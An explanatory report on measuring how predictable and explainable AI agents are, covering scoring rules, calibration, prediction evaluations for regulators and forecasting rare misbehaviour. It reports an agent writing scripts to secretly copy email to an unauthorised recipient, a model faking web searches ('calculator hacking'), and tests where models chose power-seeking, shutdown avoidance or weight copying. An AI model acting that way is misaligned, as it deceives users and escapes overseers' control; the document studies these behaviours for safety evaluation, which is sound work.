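# Measuring how predictable and explainable AI agents are, and using the measures to steer research

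## What it means for an agent to be predictable or explainable

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions, such as searching a database, running code, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. Software around the model turns some of its output into tool calls, which are commands that other programs carry out. The software then returns each result to the model, which chooses the next step. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, including the sequence of actions it took. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds to its definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight, but an agent that needs a clerk's approval for every refund raises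 the same problems of prediction.

The behaviour of a plain language model is the text it produces. An agent's behaviour also includes its actions, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The book concludes that even an engineer who knew everything about a model's design and training data might not be able to foresee how the model responds in different situations, because the interactions are too complex.

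Real developers are in a similar position. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), but wrote that it was uncertain.

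One proposal is to score agents publicly on how well others can predict their behaviour and on how much explanations of that behaviour help. The argument is that researchers will then work to raise these scores, as they already do for capability. Whether this would do any good depends first on what the scores measure, because "predictable" and "explainable" can each mean several things.

### What an average leaves out

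The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent handles product returns for an online shop. It receives a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and then issues a refund, arranges an exchange, refuses, or passes the case to a person. A run succeeds if the outcome is the one the policy requires. The agent attempts four tasks ten times each, from the same starting point every time.

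| Task | The customer's request | Successes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refund for an unopened item within the return period | 10 |
| B | Exchange for another size | 9 |
| C | Refund for one item from a discounted bundle | 5 |
| D | Refund for a damaged item after the return period | 1 |
| All tasks | | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

Agent benchmarks mostly report the average success rate, which is 62.5% in the bottom row of the table. A manager who knows only that figure will be too pessimistic about task A and far too optimistic about task D. Suppose the manager must bet on each of the next forty runs, ten per task, and the success rates don't change. With only the average, the manager does best by betting on success every time, and can expect to be right 25 times. With the whole table, the manager bets on success for A and B, on failure for D, and either way for C, and can expect to be right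 10 + 9 + 9 + 5 = 33 times.

Another agent might succeed in 62.5% of its runs on each of the four tasks. Its average would be the same, but knowing the task would not help the manager predict whether a run would succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Nor does it distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of a file. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

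### Predictable to whom, and from what

A predictor is anything that forecasts the agent's behaviour, such as a person, another model, a statistical method, or the agent itself. The manager with the table and the manager with the average are forecasting the same agent, but one does much better. Predictability is therefore a relation between an agent, a predictor, the information available to that predictor, and a range of situations, so a claim that an agent "is predictable" is incomplete unless it specifies the other three.

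*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research programme under that name, gives the relation a mathematical form. Fix the range of situations and how often each one occurs. Fix also a family of predictors and a limit on their resources, such as computing power, time or data. Every predictor in the family forecasts the outcomes, and a scoring rule compares the forecasts with what happened, with lower scores for better forecasts. The unpredictability of the agent is the average score of the best predictor in the family. In its simplest form:

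unpredictability = minimum, over all f in F, of the average of S(f(x), y)

Here x is the predictor's information about a situation, f(x) is its forecast, y is the outcome, S is the scoring rule and F is the family of predictors.

The paper illustrates the definition with six imaginary self-driving systems, all of which perform at 62.5% on average, like the returns agent. System A does worse as roads get more winding, and system B does worse as fog thickens. The performance of C and D depends on both conditions. No simple curve in these two variables fits the performance of E or F. A predictor that uses only the windingness of the road forecasts A well and C badly, but one that uses both variables can forecast C well too. A more elaborate predictor might also find a pattern in E and F, if there is one, since systems are often called unpredictable only because nobody has yet found the pattern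 with the available methods.

Some unpredictability may remain however good the forecasting method is. If an event happens at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7. The lowest possible average squared error, or Brier score, is therefore 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Task C is not necessarily a case of this kind, even though the agent succeeded in five of ten runs. Suppose that in the five successful runs the agent opened the order record before it answered the customer, and in the five failures it answered first. Someone forecasting before the run begins can still do no better than a coin toss, but someone who sees the first action would have predicted all ten outcomes correctly.

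Published work also shows that an agent's predictability depends on the predictor and the information it has. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) compares methods for forecasting the decisions of unfamiliar bargaining and negotiation agents after the predictor has seen between zero and sixteen earlier interactions. In a small pilot with five agents of each kind, giving a language model room to reason at length improved some of its forecasts, especially when it had seen few interactions. With sixteen interactions, an "observer-augmented" model still forecast better than the language model for both kinds of agent.

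How predictable an agent is also depends on the range of situations considered. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), an outside observer inferred what a model "believed" from its behaviour and used that to forecast choices the observer had not seen. For less capable models, the forecasts became significantly less accurate on kinds of instruction the observer had no examples of. More capable models behaved more coherently across settings. The study tested single choices rather than runs of many steps, but the same caution applies to agents. A good record of forecasting how an agent handles refunds may be weak evidence that the observer can forecast how it handles exchanges.

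Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's confidence tracks its success. They measure confidence by asking the agent to rate itself after it finishes. The predictor is therefore the agent, and the information it can use includes everything that happened in the run. These ratings can help a manager decide which finished cases to check, but not which requests to keep away from the agent.

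### An explanation can convince and still be false

An explanation is a usable account of why an agent did what it did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three common forms. Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output, natural-language explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences, and a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. All three simplify what happens inside the model, and any of them can be wrong.

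Suppose the returns agent refuses a refund and writes that the return period has ended. The explanation is plausible, because it is clear and the policy does contain such a rule. The shop then changes the purchase date so that the request falls inside the period, and the agent refuses again. The agent in fact refuses whenever the message contains the word "damaged", so its explanation was not faithful to the cause of the refusal.

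The distinction predates language-model agents. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's decision. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

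Readers can make the same mistake with a chain of thought, because it looks like a record of the model's computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the written steps can lead validly to the answer without being the computation the model performed, and can omit factors that influenced the result. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that users may rely too heavily on such reasoning even when it is incorrect.

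Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A benchmark that asks human raters whether an explanation seems right therefore measures plausibility, even if its score has another name.

Sun lists usefulness as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve what they set out to do. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. This is a problem for scoring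 explanations by the forecasts they make possible, because a system like this would score well.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Perfect faithfulness is too strict a requirement, because every explanation leaves something out and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails.

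Interpretability is research aimed at producing such explanations, often by examining a model's internal computations. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Casper and Mindermann report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes the two, using "explainability" for accounts of the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose.

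Most of the evidence on explanations concerns models that give one answer to one input. An agent's run is harder to explain because it has many steps, and explaining one may not explain the others. For example, a faithful explanation of why the returns agent looked up the wrong order at its third step doesn't show why it failed to notice the error at its fifth. Casper and Mindermann describe a growing consensus that conventional explanation methods are of limited use for explaining an agent's whole process, from forming a goal to evaluating the outcome.

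### How the properties come apart

An agent can be perfectly predictable and do harm every time. If the returns agent paid every refund twice, anyone who had watched it for a morning could predict the next case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability so that a system that always fails scores zero, the same as one that always succeeds, and it therefore recommends that developers weigh predictability against performance. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can do well on their measures, by behaving consistently and estimating its chance of success accurately, while pursuing goals that its user never intended.

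Consistency, meaning how alike an agent's outcomes and actions are when the same task is repeated, does not explain why the agent acts as it does. On task A, the agent succeeded ten times out of ten. It may compare the purchase date with the policy, or it may issue a refund whenever a message contains the word "unopened". Either rule would produce the same ten successes, so a predictor can forecast the eleventh run without knowing which one the agent follows. The two rules would lead to different actions if a customer wanted to return an unopened gift card, which the shop does not take back.

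An explanation can also be correct and still leave the next outcome uncertain. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from a range of likely ones. Suppose researchers examine the model's internal activity on task C and find that it gives about equal probability to two readings of the policy's sentence about bundles, and that the random choice of a single word determines which reading the agent follows. That explanation would be faithful and fairly complete. Before that word is chosen, the chance of success on the next run would still be about one in two, but the shop would know which sentence of its policy to rewrite.

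## Setting the prediction task: who forecasts what, and from which information

The designer of a prediction test has to choose what to forecast, who or what will forecast it, what information the predictor may use, how much the test situations differ from those already seen, and which baseline to compare the forecasts with.

### What to forecast

For most purposes, the best thing to forecast is whether a run will succeed. Success is easy to score, and the manager of the returns agent needs to know how likely it is when deciding which requests to send the agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting "validity", which covers success and any other measurable result that matters, such as safety, fairness or response time. Passengers in a self-driving car need to foresee whether it will arrive safely, but they don't need to foresee every turn, which depends partly on other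 traffic.

However, a forecast of success leaves out how the agent fails. On task D the returns agent fails nine times in ten, and the shop will want to know whether it refuses valid claims or pays invalid ones. Forecasting the next action is more useful when someone can still step in, for example just before the agent calls the payment tool. It also yields several forecasts per run, though many of them may be trivial. If the agent begins nearly every run by looking up the order, a predictor can score well by forecasting the look-up.

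Forecasting the whole run, with every action in order, is much harder. A predictor that gets each action right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get every action in a ten-step run right only 35% of the time. It will also lose points over differences that don't matter, such as whether the agent read the policy before or after the order. Such forecasts are useful mainly when the steps matter as much as the result, for instance when the agent must verify a customer's identity before it opens the account.

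For rare and harmful behaviour, the useful forecast is the rate, or the chance of at least one case, because a predictor may have no way to tell which request will go wrong. Suppose the returns agent pays a refund into the wrong account once in every 10,000 requests. The chance of this happening at least once is about 1% in 100 test runs, but more than 99% in 50,000 real requests.

### Who forecasts, and what the predictor may know

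People are the natural predictors if the question is whether customers or managers can rely on the agent sensibly, but they often forecast badly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people's forecasts of an AI model's success had an average Brier score of about 0.25, against 0.15 for a predictor whose probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would also score 0.25. The participants judged the model as they would a person, distrusting it after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question.

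The agent can also forecast its own success, or a separate statistical model can learn to do so from the agent's past results. The same paper describes a comparison of the two on four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in a task that involved putting messy data into a standard format. The models' own confidence had Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, slightly better than the separate predictor's 0.125 to 0.144. But a user must run the model to get its confidence, whereas the separate predictor could screen tasks in advance. Rejecting tasks to which the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

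The meaning of a good score depends on what the predictor could see. If the predictor sees only a written description of the agent and the task, the test measures what a buyer could know in advance. A predictor that sees records of past runs has information closer to a manager's. Access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, makes it possible to test interpretability research. Two groups forecast the same runs from the same records, but only one may also examine the weights. The difference between their scores shows how much the access helped. Seeing part of the run or its output makes forecasting easier, but the forecast may come after the harm has happened.

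Test cases also vary in how far they are from what the predictor has seen. New customers with requests like those in task A are close, a new kind of return is further away, and a new payment tool or a rewritten policy may be further still. Nearby cases are appropriate if the shop will keep using the agent in the same way. Distant cases are better evidence that the predictor understands the agent, because repeating past success rates no longer works. A benchmark should report scores for nearby and distant cases separately, since otherwise its designers could raise the average by adding easy cases.

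### Scoring a forecast against a baseline

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the agent's own task the "base problem" and forecasting the agent's success the "alternative problem". It defines unpredictability over combinations of a task, a system and a user. If only the task varies, the definition covers one agent working for one user. The paper also gives a version for processes that unfold over time, in which the predictor knows the history up to time t and forecasts validity h steps later. After the third step of a run, for example, it could use those three steps to forecast validity at the fifth.

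The definition uses the best score that any predictor in a family achieves, so testing one predictor gives only a lower bound on how predictable the agent is.

The definition requires a strictly proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and only by doing so. The Brier score is one. For N forecasts f, with outcomes o coded as 0 or 1, it is

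Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (f − o)²

If the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is randomness that no forecaster can remove, and the second is zero only when f = p. On task B, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09, and a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.10. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because it averages 0.18 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.10 for the forecast of 1, which rewards false certainty. The log score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes a confident mistake much more severely.

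The table gives the expected Brier scores for the returns agent, first for a manager who forecasts the overall average of 0.625 for every run and then for one who knows each task's success rate.

| Task | Success rate | Score when forecasting 0.625 | Score when forecasting the task's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.141 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.166 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.09 |
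| Average | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.1075 |

Skill is the share of the baseline's score that the better forecast removes:

skill = 1 − 0.1075/0.234 = 54%

Knowing the task helps most on D and hardly at all on C. The calculation assumes the manager knows the true rates. If the manager estimated them from ten earlier runs of each task, chance errors in the estimates would raise both scores a little and reduce the expected skill to about 50%.

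Measured skill can vary greatly with the baseline. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports forecasts of whether agents in a competition would complete navigation tasks in a simulated environment. A statistical model that used all the task's features and the agent's identity scored 0.148. Its skill is 67% relative to always forecasting the more common outcome (0.453), 40% relative to using the average success rate of all agents (0.248), and 16% relative to using each agent's own average (0.176). The 16% figure is the relevant one for claiming that the model captures more than how good each agent is. A reduced model that used only three task features and the agent's identity scored 0.154, nearly as well as the full model.

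Without a baseline, even a careful author can misread a score. Predictability here means the chance that the best predictor correctly predicts whether a program will succeed. In an invented example, the paper gives a predictability of 0.20 to a program that sends each complaint to one of five departments at random. But a predictor that always predicts failure would be right 80% of the time, so the figure should be at least 0.80.

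Tasks B and D both have a Brier score of 0.09, although the agent usually succeeds at B and usually fails at D. To tell such cases apart, the paper defines a "validity envelope", the largest range of situations in which the agent succeeds often enough and the forecast error is small enough. If the shop requires a success rate of at least 90% and a Brier score of at most 0.05, the envelope for whole tasks consists of A and B, which together have a success rate of 95% and a Brier score of 0.045.

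### Chan's prediction evaluation

A developer who has tested a model in some situations needs to know how far the results carry over to others, because users will find situations that nobody tested. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes to check this with a prediction evaluation, in which someone forecasts the results of evaluations before anyone runs them. His main example is a hypothetical licensing system in which developers need a regulator's approval to release certain high-risk models. It works as follows:

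1. The developer submits a model and the results of its initial evaluations.
2. The regulator builds a separate set of test evaluations, with the same category of task but a wider variety of inputs.
3. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run these tests on the model.
4. The regulator describes the tests in detail, and the developer says for each one whether the model will succeed.
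5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the forecasts.

If the developer's forecasts are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to trust the developer's safety claims less. It could ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the forecasts improve.

The third step prevents a developer from running the tests and submitting the results as its forecast. A regulator could also limit the developer's time, computing power, access to the model, or the description it gets of the tests. Chan warns against restrictions so tight that nobody could forecast even a well-understood model. The regulator could also make the tests imitate what happens after release by changing the tools available to the model or the way the environment responds to its actions.

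Chan sets the chance baseline for yes-or-no questions at 50%, which is too low if the model usually succeeds. When a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything about the model. Chan's other standard avoids this problem by requiring the developer to beat a control group that forecasts the same tests knowing only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power was used to train it.

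Suppose the regulator gives the returns agent two new tasks, ten runs each, and asks for probabilities instead of yes-or-no forecasts. One task is a refund for an unopened gift card, which the policy forbids, and the other is an exchange for another colour. The developer has noticed that the agent tends to pay whenever a message contains the word "unopened", and forecasts success rates of 0.3 for the gift card and 0.9 for the exchange. The control group knows only the agent's old average and forecasts 0.625 for both. The agent succeeds in two of the gift card runs and nine of the exchange runs. The developer's Brier score is 0.13 and the control group's is 0.253, so the developer's skill is 49%. Judging a developer would take far more than two tasks, but the calculation would be the same.

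The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Underestimating a dangerous capability may harm society, whereas overestimating it mostly harms the developer. But if a regulator penalised underestimates more heavily, the scoring rule would no longer be proper, and developers would do best to exaggerate every danger. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the forecasts, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate.

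Chan is not sure that prediction evaluations are worth running. A developer that doubts its initial results could run more evaluations instead. If those also suggest that the model is safe, releasing it might be justified even if some of the details were surprising. Forecasting accuracy may also differ too little between developers, or between models, to be worth measuring each time. If nobody can forecast evaluation results well, that would be important to know, but regulators would not need to rediscover it with every application. Chan recommends that developers start with their own experiments, where little depends on the result and they can vary the time and information forecasters get.

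### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has tried something related, but its forecasters could run the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release, and later graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

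For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They had also preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than a simple baseline, the rate of each misbehaviour under the previous model, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average log score was no better than the baseline's (p = 0.66). It did somewhat better against forecasts derived from OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, outperforming them on 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047).

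The simulation was more useful when rates changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is encouraging because developers most need a warning when something is about to change. But the researchers could sort the cases this way only after the release, so developers can't use this result to decide in advance when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

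Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so even a rough forecast that ranks them correctly will produce a high correlation.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

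The calculator-hacking error would barely change a Brier score. It would add about 0.0000001, the squared difference between the two rates, to the score of about 0.00035 that even a perfect forecast would have received. Benchmarks for rare behaviour therefore need to compare rates by their ratio or use a log score.

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return, and running an untested agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding runs from OpenAI staff. This model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close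 to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to another model, but not that forecasts of an agent's misbehaviour are accurate. OpenAI says it has already used the method to inform deployment decisions.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. They estimate each request's "elicitation probability", which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If one reply in a hundred does, the probability is 0.01. They then study how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases, because most of the danger often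 comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

They write Q(n) for the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. On certain assumptions about the extremes of the distribution, it follows approximately

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose customers of the returns agent try to talk it into refunds that the policy forbids. In a test with 1,000 such messages, the most dangerous 1% succeed at least once in a thousand attempts, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least once in a hundred. The negative logarithm falls from 6.9 to 4.6, by a third, for a tenfold increase in n. If it continues to fall by a third each time, Q(10,000) is 4.6% and Q(100,000) is 13%. The shop should then expect the most dangerous of 100,000 messages to work about once in eight attempts, although no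 message in the test came close to that.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, instead of only the most dangerous ones, did worse. Its forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their own method.

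Jones and colleagues also tested choices closer to those of an agent. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might write for a health or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power, keep it from going offline, or copy its weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in more open situations.

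They experiment with at most a thousand times as many requests as in the test, and they assume that requests after release are of the same kind. But people who want to misuse a model will adapt their requests to it.

### What past behaviour cannot settle

Even unlimited records of an agent's behaviour may not determine what it will do once its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an observer who sees the agent's situations, decisions and results but not its internal workings. They assume the agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and chooses the decision with the best expected result under that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

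An agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must show that the agent would prefer some other decision under every causal model that fits the records.

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Two patients in five have a certain level of blood pressure, and the other three have a different one. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone to the first level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the earlier records equally well. The share of good outcomes each model implies is as follows:

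| | Before the change, both models | After the change, first model | After the change, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model chooses treatment 1 before the change. Afterwards, an agent with the first model still chooses treatment 1, but an agent with the second switches to treatment 0. The observer cannot know which will happen, so the agent is not even weakly predictable.

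This is because three of the five patients did not have the first level of blood pressure before, and the records don't show how the treatments would work for them at that level. Among the two who had it, treatment 1 produced one more good outcome than treatment 0, an advantage of 0.2 averaged over all five. The other three could add between −0.6 and 0.6, so the agent may expect treatment 1 to be better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. In this simple case, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's recorded advantage is greater than the share of patients with no relevant record. If 95% of patients had already had the first level, a recorded advantage of more than 0.05 would be enough.

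Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. Information about the new environment can help, but in their example the observer can't rule out either treatment even when everyone knows that the proportion of patients with high blood pressure has risen from 40% to 90%. Weaker assumptions generally widen the range of possibilities. For instance, if the agent is only approximately right about the effects of its decisions, it might consider treatment 1 worse by as much as 0.55 instead of 0.4.

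An agent may still behave predictably after a change. The theorems concern only what the records alone can prove, and an observer may forecast correctly by guessing reasonably at the agent's causal model. The returns agent's developer did this when forecasting the gift-card refunds, because the agent's record on unopened items fitted more than one rule. Examining the model's internal workings might show whether such a guess is right. The observer can also collect more varied records. Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments, each with different variables deliberately changed, narrows the range of what it might do in a new one. For a prediction evaluation, initial tests that change the policy, the tools or the customers one at a time are therefore more useful than many more runs of the same four tasks.

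## Measuring whether success can be forecast: calibration and discrimination

The manager of the returns agent wants a probability of success for each request, so they can decide which requests a person should handle. Methods for estimating this probability differ in how much they cost, who can use them, and whether they produce the estimate before or after the agent has paid the refund.

### Where the probability comes from

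The simplest way to forecast whether an agent will succeed is to ask it. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models how likely they were to know the answer to a question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to whole runs, using a second agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success before, during or after a run. Anyone who can use an agent can do this without records of past runs. But the second agent reads files before it answers, which adds to the cost. Reviewing finished work took about 13 steps and $0.23, and a review that searched for bugs took about 23 steps and $0.52.

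Another way to forecast success is to read the model's internal activity while it works. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts success from the numbers inside the language model when it chooses an action. They estimate that using a trained probe takes less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, because the language model has already computed those numbers. The main requirements are runs with known outcomes to train the probe on and access to the internal activity. A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has that access, but one that uses a company's model over the internet usually doesn't.

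Some providers reveal the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) forecasts success from features of the whole run, including how these probabilities change from step to step and how many steps the agent took.

Finally, a separate forecaster trained on past results costs very little to use, and a buyer could train one on published results. But producing those results is expensive. Testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, costs $350 to $500 on average, according to *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026).

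### Two ways for a forecast to be good

Forecasts are calibrated if the agent succeeds in about 80% of the runs for which the forecast was 0.8, and likewise for every other number. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural-network classifiers in 2017. It sorts the forecasts into groups, usually ten of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on), and compares the average forecast in each group with the success rate:

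ECE = the sum over all groups of (n/N) × |average forecast − success rate|

Here n is the number of runs in the group and N is the total number of runs. Zero is the best score.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but one can calculate it without drawing the curve. Pair every successful run with every failed run, and count how often the success had the higher forecast:

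AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A score of 1 means that every success had a higher forecast than every failure, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

The returns agent succeeded in 25 of its 40 runs and failed in 15, which makes 375 pairs of one success and one failure. If the forecast for each run is the task's true success rate, 321 pairs are in the right order, 43 are tied and 11 are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (321 + 21.5)/375 = 0.91. The table compares this with three other sets of forecasts for the same runs.

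| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.625 every time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.234 |
| The task's true rate | 0 | 0.91 | 0.1075 |
| Half the task's true rate | 0.3125 | 0.91 | 0.237 |

An agent that always states a 0.9 chance of success is overconfident, and its Brier score is worse than if it always stated its average success rate, 0.625. Always stating 0.625 reduces the calibration error to zero, but the manager still can't tell which requests are more likely to succeed. If the agent instead states half the true success rate for each request, its forecasts are too low but rank the requests in the same order as the true rates. The AUROC is therefore the same as for the true rates, but the Brier score is slightly worse than for always stating 0.625.

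Benchmark designers also need to specify how they score ties. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page that documents a set of reliability scores for agents, counts a tie as half, as above. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts it as a failure to separate the two runs, which lowers 0.91 to 0.86 and gives any constant forecast a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Constant forecasts could easily occur in practice. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found that a small agent, when made to give its most likely answer, forecast exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check.

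Real forecasts can have a near-perfect calibration error and still be useless. Mammen and colleagues forecast whether a small DeepSeek model would succeed on Python tasks from the average probability of the words it wrote, after fitting that average to past outcomes. The calibration error was 0.002, but the AUROC was only 0.52, and the Brier score of 0.230 was no better than always forecasting the model's success rate of 35.6%. The probe was much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.784 and a Brier score of 0.179, even though its calibration error was higher, at 0.040.

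A benchmark should therefore report the calibration error, the AUROC and the Brier score together, along with the success rate p. The success rate gives the baseline for the Brier score, p(1 − p), which is low when p is near 0 or 1. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs and always states 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, less than half the best score in the table, even though its forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures.

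### How well agents forecast their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files in real software projects. Before the run, the estimating agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything. After the run, it could also see the proposed solution. The last column below gives the Brier score for always forecasting the model's actual success rate.

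| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after run | AUROC before run | AUROC after run | Brier score after run | Brier score of actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three were very overconfident, and always forecasting the overall success rate would have given a much better Brier score. Surprisingly, forecasts made before the run discriminated slightly better than those made after it, when the estimating agent had more information. With 100 tasks, the difference isn't statistically significant for any one model, but it was in the same direction for all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one task involving a web browser's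 dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing the solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

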